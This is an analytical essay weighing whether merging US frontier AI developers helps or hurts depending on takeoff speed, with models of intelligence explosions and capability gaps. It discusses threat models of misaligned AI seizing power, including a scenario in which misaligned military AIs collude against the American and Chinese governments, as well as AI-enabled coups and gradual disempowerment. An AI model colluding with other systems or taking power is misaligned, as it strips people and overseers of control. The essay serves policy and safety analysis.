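# How takeoff speed changes the case for merging frontier AI developers

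## Merging AI developers, takeoff speed and two ways of losing control

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has several with similar capabilities. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Some researchers, officials and commentators would prefer a single developer. It would have no domestic rival to stay ahead of, so it could spend more time on safety, and a government might find it easier to protect from theft. But it would also control an extremely powerful technology with no domestic peer to check it.

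Versions of this idea have circulated for some years. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the vulnerability of AI research to espionage, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, with the US government in charge. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

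Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power, but they cannot say how large either effect would be. They think it could either increase or reduce racing with China, and could make the models more or less secure. Their best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They are not confident in this, and they think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

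### What counts as a merger

Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Both options would need substantial government involvement. In a discussion under the note, one of them gives a shorter test, which is whether "there's just one project doing pre-training". Pre-training is the long and expensive first phase of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Companies then adapt the model to particular uses, which is called fine-tuning. The test is sensible because nobody can fine-tune or sell a frontier model until somebody has pre-trained it, so a project with sole control of pre-training can decide who else gets to use the result.

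"One project" here means a single Western project. Davidson and Hadshar more or less equate the West with the United States because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for serious developers to emerge outside the US and China. The merger would not include China's developers, so it would end the race within the US but may well intensify the race with China.

A merger also differs from nationalisation, although the two often occur together. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI out of the hands of "oligarchs", but a state could own three AI companies and keep all three training separate models. A government could also bring about a merger without owning any of the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive control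 the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project by claiming the computing power that such training requires.

Whether strict regulation amounts to a merger is more contentious. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note compares building each new AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws, so the commenter wants a single, careful process to decide who trains which models and how. The commenter argues that regulation strong enough to do this is already centralisation. The reply in defence of the note is that safety rules and approval requirements for new training runs do not count as centralisation, because they differ greatly from one project having sole control of the technology.

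Both positions make sense for different purposes. If the concern is how many dangerous training runs take place, a strict licensing body and a merged project do much the same job. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about power, because under licensing several organisations still have frontier models. Each employs people who could recognise and expose another's misconduct, and each has a commercial reason to sell access to outsiders. The licensing body can refuse a training run, but it has no frontier model of its own to use against anyone.

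Some cases are borderline. The government might limit a single project to pre-training and safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. This is a merger, even though many firms stay in business. Requiring five companies to get a central body's approval before each trains a much more capable model is regulation, even though that body can halt all five.

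### Takeoff speed, leads and decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both ends of that interval hard to define. Roughly human-level ability at AI research is a somewhat clearer starting point. Takeoff speed is then how quickly AI goes from that level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years.

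In the same post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra herself prefers to measure takeoff by its effects on physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year. On the fast view, fully automating AI research starts a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, leading to a vastly superhuman system within months. Much of this could happen in software on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion, and physical technology would barely change while it lasted. Afterwards, the system would take months, weeks or even days to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries.

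The slow view has a feedback loop too, but it starts only once machines have also automated the physical side of AI, such as chipmaking, so it builds more gradually and visibly. Cotra stresses that even this "slow" takeoff transforms the world within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

AI's capabilities and its impact on the world may therefore grow at different speeds. Davidson's earlier forecasting study, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, separates the takeoff in capabilities from the takeoff in impact. The capabilities takeoff matters first for merging, because it determines how far ahead of its rivals one developer can get before anyone outside has had time to react.

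Informed people still disagree about which kind of takeoff to expect. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave a probability of around 20%, and Kokotajlo one above 50%, that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. These estimates depend on both the speed of takeoff and its timing, so they are only a rough guide to either. But they suggest that neither a fast nor a slow takeoff is safe to assume.

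A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, usually a matter of months. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are, and it depends on both the lead and the pace of progress. If AI research runs at its ordinary pace, a three-month lead amounts to three months of ordinary progress, and customers may hardly notice the difference. If research runs at ten times that pace, the same lead amounts to thirty months of ordinary progress. Cotra argues that the closeness of today's companies in calendar time would therefore offer little reassurance once AI had greatly accelerated AI research.

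If the gap grows large enough, it may become a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority, in technology and otherwise, that is sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Davidson tends to use a stricter and more measurable standard, under which the actor must control more than 99% of economic output and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. Bostrom's definition concerns what an actor could do, so a company or state with weapons that nobody could resist would meet it at once, even if it produced a small share of the world's goods and never used the weapons. It would meet Davidson's standard only after it had used its position, or grown, to reach that share of output.

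In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how a country could pass the 99% mark through growth alone, without military action or any breach of international norms. World output would eventually have to double every couple of years, compared with roughly every thirty years for national economies in recent history. So the claim that a fast takeoff gives the leader a decisive advantage is easier to defend on Bostrom's definition than on Davidson's, and an argument that switches between the two definitions will look stronger than it is.

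### Fast takeover and gradual disempowerment

Neither definition specifies who holds the advantage, which could be a government, a company or an AI system. In the threat model of fast takeover, it is the AI. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humanity. The systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. They seize power suddenly after a rapid rise in capability, and everyone loses power, including the executives of the company that built them and the government that was meant to supervise them.

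Writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, hold a stark version of this view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI of human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely cause human extinction. They point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The example is suggestive, but Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, unlike AI research.

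The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more quantitative warning in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of his position that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The AIs that take over need not all come from one developer. Cotra describes a case in which the misaligned systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments despite having different goals.

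In gradual disempowerment, a threat model set out by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors in 2025, people lose influence step by step because AI outcompetes them in the economy, the state and culture. This involves no coordinated seizure of power, and it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Workers and ordinary citizens would probably lose influence early, and eventually even company heads and politicians might be unable to steer events. Power drifts towards AI systems and towards institutions that no longer depend on people, and no one in particular takes control. The process would take years or longer, though a handful might be enough.

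The threat makes sense because institutions currently depend on people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most government revenue, that reason would disappear, though elections might continue.

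Fast takeover goes naturally with a fast takeoff, and gradual disempowerment with a slow one, because replacing people with machines in offices, factories and ministries takes time. But the pairing is loose, since a country could hand much of its decision-making to AI over several years and then suffer a sudden takeover that the handover made easier.

### Power concentration among people

In both threat models, humanity loses control. Power concentration differs in that a small group of people gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for its extreme form. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

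On their account, the power can accumulate at any speed. One lab or country may build a lead over years, an intelligence explosion may open a gap rapidly, or someone may gain control of existing systems in an instant through hacking, policy or force. A government order to merge all developers could come close to the last case because it would transfer control of every frontier model by policy.

Such concentration may follow from either kind of takeoff, and it does not require misaligned AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three things that would help a small group seize a state: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that outsiders struggle to detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. All three become more useful to such a group as AI becomes more obedient. The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths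 to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The estimate deserves little weight because it rests on gut judgements and a simple model that uses more gut judgements as inputs. But the risk it describes is separate from AI takeover, since it arises even when AI does what its controllers intend.

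In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors follow within months. Fearing China, the US government consolidates all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives, with Apex holding three of the nine seats. Over the next six years, Apex's systems come to draft the council's proposals, assess its options and filter its information. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other firm could take control outright, but they no longer need to. The scenario includes both an intelligence explosion and a merger, yet power concentrates gradually and in human hands.

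The boundary between the two dangers may be hard to see in practice. *New 80k problem profile*, which announced the 80,000 Hours profile, reports two complaints about it: most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, and either outcome would destroy most of the value of the future. Still, the dangers are worth separating because a merger could plausibly reduce one and increase the other. If it gave researchers time to fix a misaligned system, it would lower the risk of AI takeover but also give the people in charge of the project a more dependable tool for seizing power.

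How much a merger adds to the human danger depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson and Hadshar note that a merger adds less if power would concentrate heavily even with several projects. In a fast takeoff, the first developer might gain decisive power even without a merger, while in a slow takeoff the merger itself might create the concentration. If so, a merger would add more to the danger when takeoff is slow.

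## The argument compares outcomes with and without a merger

Whether takeoff speed decides the case for merging depends on what would happen with a merger and what would happen without one. The argument makes claims about both, and separating its premises makes it easier to test.

For a fast takeoff, they are:

1. Without a merger, the first developer to automate AI research gets so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
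2. A few people, in that company or in the government that controls it, then hold power that nobody can check.
3. A merger would put a few people in much the same position, so it adds little concentration.
4. A merger would also end the domestic race and leave more time for safety work. This lowers the risk of losing control to AI by more than the merger raises the risk of concentration.

So a merger is better than no merger. For a slow takeoff, the premises are:

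1. Without a merger, several developers stay close enough to compete with one another and expose one another's misconduct.
2. No small group gains unchecked power, or at least this is unlikely.
3. A merger removes the competitors, so it creates most of the concentration that follows.
4. Developers and governments have years to find and correct dangerous faults in any case, so a merger lowers the risk of losing control only slightly.

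So a merger is worse than no merger.

The claims about power cannot settle on their own whether a merger is a good idea, though people who say that takeoff speed settles the question usually have only those claims in mind. Someone could accept that a merger adds almost no concentration of power in a fast takeoff and still oppose it, because it might spur China to go faster and leave everyone less time for safety. The fast-takeoff version of the argument also assumes that the leader's AI does what its controllers intend, since otherwise the AI would hold the decisive advantage instead of them.

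### Where the two halves come from

The central idea is that a merger adds less to the concentration of power if power would concentrate anyway. It comes from a Forethought note that Davidson and Hadshar released in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They think how much a merger adds also depends on how well the project's designers limit the project's power.

They do not mention takeoff speed at that point, but it becomes relevant in an appendix on whether a single project is inevitable. One argument for inevitability is that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage once it had automated AI research. They write that this would "effectively centralize all power in that project". This argument is very close to the first premise for a fast takeoff.

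But Davidson and Hadshar do not predict that this premise will hold. They are very concerned about the risk, but think governments have several ways to prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. Governments could also legally require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. They think such measures, if implemented well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

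So they endorse only a conditional claim, and they doubt that its condition has to hold. Anyone who uses their note to support merging in a fast takeoff also needs a reason to expect these measures to fail, most obviously that governments might not have time to put them in place.

The slow-takeoff half of the argument comes from a blunter source, a comment under the essay on AI and extinction by Bensinger and colleagues. The commenter, evidently Roko Mijic, wrote that centralising AI in a slow takeoff "just enables tyranny" and might lock people permanently into a police state. Mijic had opened the exchange by arguing that markets and institutions, not any one powerful agent, determine how the world goes. In his view, a misaligned AI firm would have to compete with every other AI firm, and with governments that had their own AI and an interest in protecting property. Another participant answered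 that human concentration of power and AI takeover are different risks and need different handling. Mijic replied that it depends on whether takeoff is fast and localised or slower, with growth spread widely.

But besides a slow takeoff, he also assumes that AI does not improve itself recursively and that further intelligence brings diminishing returns, so that AI "looks a lot like any other technology". On those assumptions there is little danger of losing control, and a merger would concentrate power for almost no benefit, which is why he uses the word "just".

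A slow takeoff does not guarantee any of this. Someone else in the same discussion described how gradual disempowerment could happen legally, with AI firms much smarter than today's taking most people's property through small print, manipulative advertising and lobbying. A merger might not prevent that. But the argument about slow takeoff is easier to defend if it assumes that a merger reduces the risk only slightly than if it relies on Mijic's suggestion that a merger does no good. Mijic also does not say that centralising would be wise in a fast takeoff, so he is a source for only the slow-takeoff half of the argument.

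### What the comparison measures

The two halves share a formula. The net value of a merger is the fall in the risk of losing control to AI minus the added concentration. If L is the probability that humanity loses control to AI, and C is the probability that a few people seize lasting power, then:

**net value = (L without merger − L with merger) − (C with merger − C without merger)**

This treats the two outcomes as equally bad. It also treats them as mutually exclusive, since otherwise a future in which both happened would count twice.

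The argument considers how much a merger would change the concentration of power, because a decision to merge cannot affect concentration that would have occurred anyway. Davidson and Hadshar write that centralising would be "an extreme concentration of power". Taken alone, that describes a level of concentration, and it would be equally true if one company were about to dominate without a merger. Their supporting reasons are relevant because they compare outcomes with and without a merger: with one project, there would be no competing Western developers, the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, and the project would be more closely tied to the US government.

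The Forethought note makes the same kind of comparison in a footnote. If serious Western developers were spread across several countries instead of all being in the United States, a merger would still end in one project, but it would concentrate power more because power would have been more dispersed at the start. The benefits would also be greater, because governments find it harder to restrain a race across borders.

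The level of risk does matter for other decisions. The formula only compares merging with not merging, and if both carry a high risk of catastrophe, a government has good reason to look for a third option, such as slowing all its developers down.

The comparison also has to use the same no-merger outcome when estimating a merger's benefits and its harms. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a merger might not reduce racing by much, because the alternative could be several well-regulated companies competing partly on safety. An advocate of merging might assume a reckless race when estimating the safety benefit, and a single dominant company when estimating the added concentration. Either assumption could be reasonable, but an advocate who uses both has to explain how both could happen in the same future, for instance if one company wins a reckless race outright.

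Either part of the formula can also have the opposite sign from the one people expect. In another footnote, Davidson and Hadshar describe a merger that reduces concentration, which makes "added concentration" negative. In their scenario, American developers would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the US could dominate the world, but bureaucracy or some other drawback of merging slows the US enough for China to keep a good deal of power. They put little weight on this because so many things would have to go a particular way.

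The safety benefit of merging can also be negative. The commenter who compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn thinks that one misaligned system could be enough for catastrophe, so fewer projects are safer. Davidson replied that one responsible project might be enough to save the others, because it could share a method for making AI safe or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. He imagined five projects, two of which have solved alignment, and compared them with one project that has a two in five chance of solving it. The lone project has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster under either assumption, while the five projects end in disaster if a single failure is enough to cause it and are safe if a single success is enough to prevent it.

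Davidson thinks one success counts for more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable safety methods to competitors, which seems a fair worry. The example makes the safety benefit of a merger look less certain than it does in the simple story, where a merger ends a race and can only help.

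### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They fit the premises and are no evidence for them, but they make the structure easier to see.

| | No merger | Merger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | | | |
| Humanity loses control to AI | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| A few people seize power | 25% | 28% | +3 points |
| Either catastrophe | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| **Slow takeoff** | | | |
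| Humanity loses control to AI | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| A few people seize power | 5% | 17% | +12 points |
| Either catastrophe | 17% | 27% | +10 points |

In the fast takeoff, the merger cuts the risk of losing control by 8 points and adds 3 points of concentration, for a net gain of 5. In the slow takeoff, it cuts the risk of losing control by 2 points and adds 12 points of concentration, for a net loss of 10.

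Merging compares more favorably with not merging in the fast takeoff, even though power is more likely to concentrate there. After a merger, a few people seize power in 28% of cases in the fast takeoff and 17% in the slow one. Someone who looked only at these percentages would wrongly object more strongly to merging in the fast takeoff.

The 3-point increase in the fast takeoff also counts less against a merger than it appears to, because it comes almost entirely from people keeping control of AI more often. Without a merger, people keep control in 70% of cases, and a few of them seize power in 25% of all cases. The chance of a seizure when AI does not take over is therefore 25 in 70, or about 36%. With a merger it is 28 in 78, which is also about 36%. In the slow takeoff, the same chance rises from about 6% (5 in 88) to about 19% (17 in 90), so most of the increase there comes from the merger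 making a seizure more likely when people keep control.

This complicates the third premise of the fast half. Even if a merger had no effect on how easily a small group could seize power, it would raise the overall probability of such a seizure by preventing some AI takeovers. The comparison should include those seizures, because preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictatorship follows.

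The comparison depends on two simplifying assumptions, that the outcomes are mutually exclusive and that they count equally. But a group could seize power with AI's help and then lose control of the AI, so both outcomes could happen. Someone who thinks one outcome is much worse than the other would also give it more weight, which could reverse either result.

### Speed stands in for concentration

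Takeoff speed matters only as a predictor of the probabilities in the formula, and it may be a poor one. The formula has no term for takeoff speed itself.

People define "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently, which complicates the comparison. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom's fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and his slow one takes decades or centuries. An AI safety textbook from the French organisation CeSIA describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years. A six-month takeoff is therefore slow for CeSIA and neither fast nor slow for Bostrom, while many people debating mergers would call it fast. Two people could agree that merging is dangerous in a slow takeoff but disagree about whether governments would have decades to respond or only one budget cycle.

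Larsen gives another reason to object to the terms in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a series of short posts. He thinks they make it easy to bring in other assumptions unnoticed, such as that in a slow takeoff the public has woken up to the danger, or that alignment is much easier. The slow-takeoff half of the argument is open to this criticism. Its premise that a merger brings only a small safety benefit is plausible if the extra years lead to better safety work and better regulation, but a country could also waste those years.

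Larsen prefers to estimate the time between milestones, such as the automation of coding, all AI research and roughly the whole economy. One respondent agrees that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defends the underlying spectrum, from smooth progress to sudden jumps, as one of the main sources of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. The two views are compatible here, because the argument about merging depends on whether one developer can get far ahead before others catch up, and both the time between milestones and the size of the jumps affect that.

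The AI researcher Richard Ngo now prefers to classify takeoffs by how concentrated they are rather than by speed. His spectrum runs from concentrated takeoffs, within one organisation in one country, to distributed ones, involving many organisations and countries. Concentration is more relevant to a merger than speed is, and it makes the argument almost impossible to dispute, because a merger would add little concentration if AI would be concentrated in one organisation anyway.

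The drawback of Ngo's spectrum is that it restates the question more precisely but leaves it open. Saying that takeoff will be concentrated without a merger already implies that a merger would add little concentration. A merger also moves a country along the spectrum by definition, so the relevant position is the one the country would have without it. Takeoff speed is a cruder variable, useful to the extent that it predicts concentration, but people can form a view of it without first deciding who will end up in control.

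"Concentration" is ambiguous as well. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates three senses:

- **Development:** how few organisations build the most advanced models.
- **Services:** how few organisations host models and provide access to them. A handful of developers could license their models to many hosts.
- **Control:** how few people or systems decide what AI does. At one extreme, every major system obeys the US president. At the other, billions of users direct AI for their own purposes, or billions of separate AI agents pursue different goals.

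Barnett thinks AI development is clearly becoming concentrated and AI services are probably consolidating, but control is still fairly dispersed because so many users decide what to do with AI. He considers a unified, misaligned AI more powerful than the rest of the world much less plausible as long as control stays dispersed.

A merger concentrates development by definition, but services could remain spread across many companies if the merged project licensed its models to them. The danger of a small group seizing power depends on who controls the models. The fast-takeoff half of the argument must therefore show both that one developer will be far ahead and that it can take control away from its users before concluding that a few people will have unchecked power.

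One commenter argues that the three senses are easily connected, because whoever dominates development or services can cut everyone else off during takeoff, and probably would. Barnett compares AI developers with Amazon, which rents out servers and ultimately controls the hardware. Amazon still cannot keep all its servers for its own use, because it depends on customers' money. Contracts and laws might bind an AI provider in a similar way, and the AI systems themselves might resist a breach. He concedes that a government could always nationalise AI by law, in which case the government may have held the real control all along.

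Barnett's answer works better for competing companies than for a merged project. A project with government funding and no domestic competitors would not need customers the way Amazon does. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if a single project were required to sell access to its models, the requirement would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. Barnett's answer is also weaker for a company in the middle of a software intelligence explosion, which might gain more by using its chips for research than by renting them out. Barnett's distinctions describe the present market well, but the commenter is probably right about these two cases, which matter most here.

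Either a fast or a slow takeoff can leave AI development concentrated in one developer or spread among several. Several developers might automate AI research within weeks of one another, or the leader's methods might leak to its competitors as quickly as it discovers them. Progress would then be very fast without leaving one developer in charge. A merger in those circumstances would create most of the concentration, as in the half of the argument about slow takeoff.

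The reverse case is a slow takeoff with few developers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow takeoff usually brings in more actors and spreads powerful models more widely. But if AGI arrives soon, newcomers will have had little time to catch up, and the leaders are likely to be today's top companies, most of them Western. A government that already had firm control of those few companies might gain less power from a merger than the argument's claim about slow takeoff implies.

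## How a short lead becomes decisive power in a fast takeoff

### Bostrom's argument about speed

The claim that a fast takeoff gives decisive power to whoever reaches superintelligence first goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He compares the leader's lead with the length of the takeoff. In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasts days, a project with a lead of a few months reaches superintelligence before its nearest rival has begun its own takeoff. If it lasts decades, several projects will be partway through at once, and none is likely to be far ahead.

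*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, lists other influences on the gap besides speed, including the diffusion of ideas, regulation or expropriation of the winner's gains, and how easily a project that is far ahead can stay there. It adds that even when takeoffs overlap, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, if progress keeps accelerating.

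Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely. He expected AI to reach a "crossover" point at which it did much of the work of improving itself, which would set off the feedback loop. *Superintelligence 6*, which summarizes his previous chapter, reports this argument but does not find it convincing.

According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a takeoff of hours or days now looks very unlikely because developers have limited computing power and need about three months to train a new frontier model. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the takeoff model that Davidson and his co-authors consulted gives a takeoff of months.

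Bostrom's argument is weaker if takeoff lasts several months. That is about as long as a typical lead, so the follower will probably start its own takeoff before the leader finishes. The case for decisive power then depends on how far apart the two get while both are improving, and working that out requires an estimate of how fast AI would improve.

### How fast the feedback loop might run

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the most explicit estimate. Its model starts when AI fully automates research at one AI company. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

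AI is still some way from the point where a fast takeoff would start. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Davidson and Houlden take their law of motion from the economics of innovation:

**rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)**

Here S is the level of software, R is research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the pace. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as software improves. Research input combines labour, with exponent α (alpha), and computing power for experiments, with exponent 1−α. Since AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to S.

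Substituting for R, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). It rises as software improves if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden express this as a ratio, the returns to software research:

**r = λα / β**

Progress accelerates only if software doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number of doublings, r, has a median estimate of 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With median values for the other parameters, each doubling of software takes about 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4, about 3% less time if r is 1.2, and about 14% less time if r is 3.6.

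The acceleration at the median is mild. Much of the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour, which is expected to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median estimate of 8.

The estimate of r is fragile. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.4, a figure for computer vision. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it again to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they reduce it in three steps to 1.2 to account for fixed computing power and the exhaustion of easy gains. Each adjustment is defensible, but several are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value at which progress would hold steady instead of speeding up.

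The model also has a ceiling on software improvement, because expert performance requires some minimum amount of computing power. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

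In about 60% of the many simulations run with parameters drawn from these ranges, the explosion compressed more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it compressed more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, which includes gains from growth in computing power, so the software has to improve about twice as fast as these figures suggest.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. It leaves out any growth in computing power after automation, which would make progress faster, and pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would make it slower. Full automation will also speed up progress less if weaker AI systems have already found the easy improvements.

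Later work has not settled the value of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It calculates that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With the same r and the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

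*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two things that r usually combines: the share of research tasks AI can do, and how much research it does per unit of computing power. A self-sustaining explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI is efficient at only some tasks, it has to wait for people to do the rest, and if it can do nearly everything but inefficiently, a fixed stock of chips produces too little research. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against treating that 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy, but the results suggest that efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

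### The objection from computing power

A more basic objection is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argue that a software explosion would soon run short of computing power. Whether it would depends crucially on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In US manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if AI research were similar, the explosion would end before software had become ten times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, at which more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips.

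Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak, and manufacturing is a distant comparison. Direct evidence is mixed. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates in its baseline that computing power and labour substitute for each other easily. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a bottleneck. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how well small experiments predict what works at full scale. Tadepalli's model does not help here, because it leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

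Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it can take over research, so that any takeoff would be spread across the economy and obvious to everyone. This looks less convincing for AI research than for their example of medical research, which involves a lot of laboratory work. AI research is mostly digital, and companies are already automating it quickly.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time taken by each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. Training runs that last months limit how short a round can be. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results barely changed. Ord's point therefore counts mainly against the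 most extreme forecasts, and a leader could still get far ahead without anything like infinite growth.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Davidson and Houlden note that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, which makes it possible to put a number on the capability gap between two developers. If the follower takes the same path as the leader but later, the gap between them is:

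**gap = 10^(pace × lead in years)**

The pace is a multiple of normal progress, so a pace of 3 means triple speed. A three-month lead is a quarter of a year, so at a pace of 1 the leader has 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times the follower's effective compute.

| Pace of progress | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Three times normal | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 32 times |
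| Ten times normal | 6.8 times | 316 times | 100,000 times |

The gap grows exponentially with the lead multiplied by the pace, so a one-month lead at triple pace produces the same gap as a three-month lead at normal pace. This also makes the gap very sensitive to diffusion. If the follower shortens a three-month lead to one month through imitation or theft, the gap shrinks from 316-fold to less than sevenfold.

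Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. On that scale, a 316-fold gap is about five-sixths of a step, a 5.6-fold gap is a quarter, and a 1.8-fold gap is a twelfth. A developer five-sixths of a step behind would struggle to sell its models, but GPT-4 did not give OpenAI anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. A step of the same size could matter far more once AI was better than people at designing weapons or breaking into computers. Davidson and Houlden suggest, very roughly, that a millionfold increase would turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast. A 316-fold gap is less than half of that increase, measured in factors of ten.

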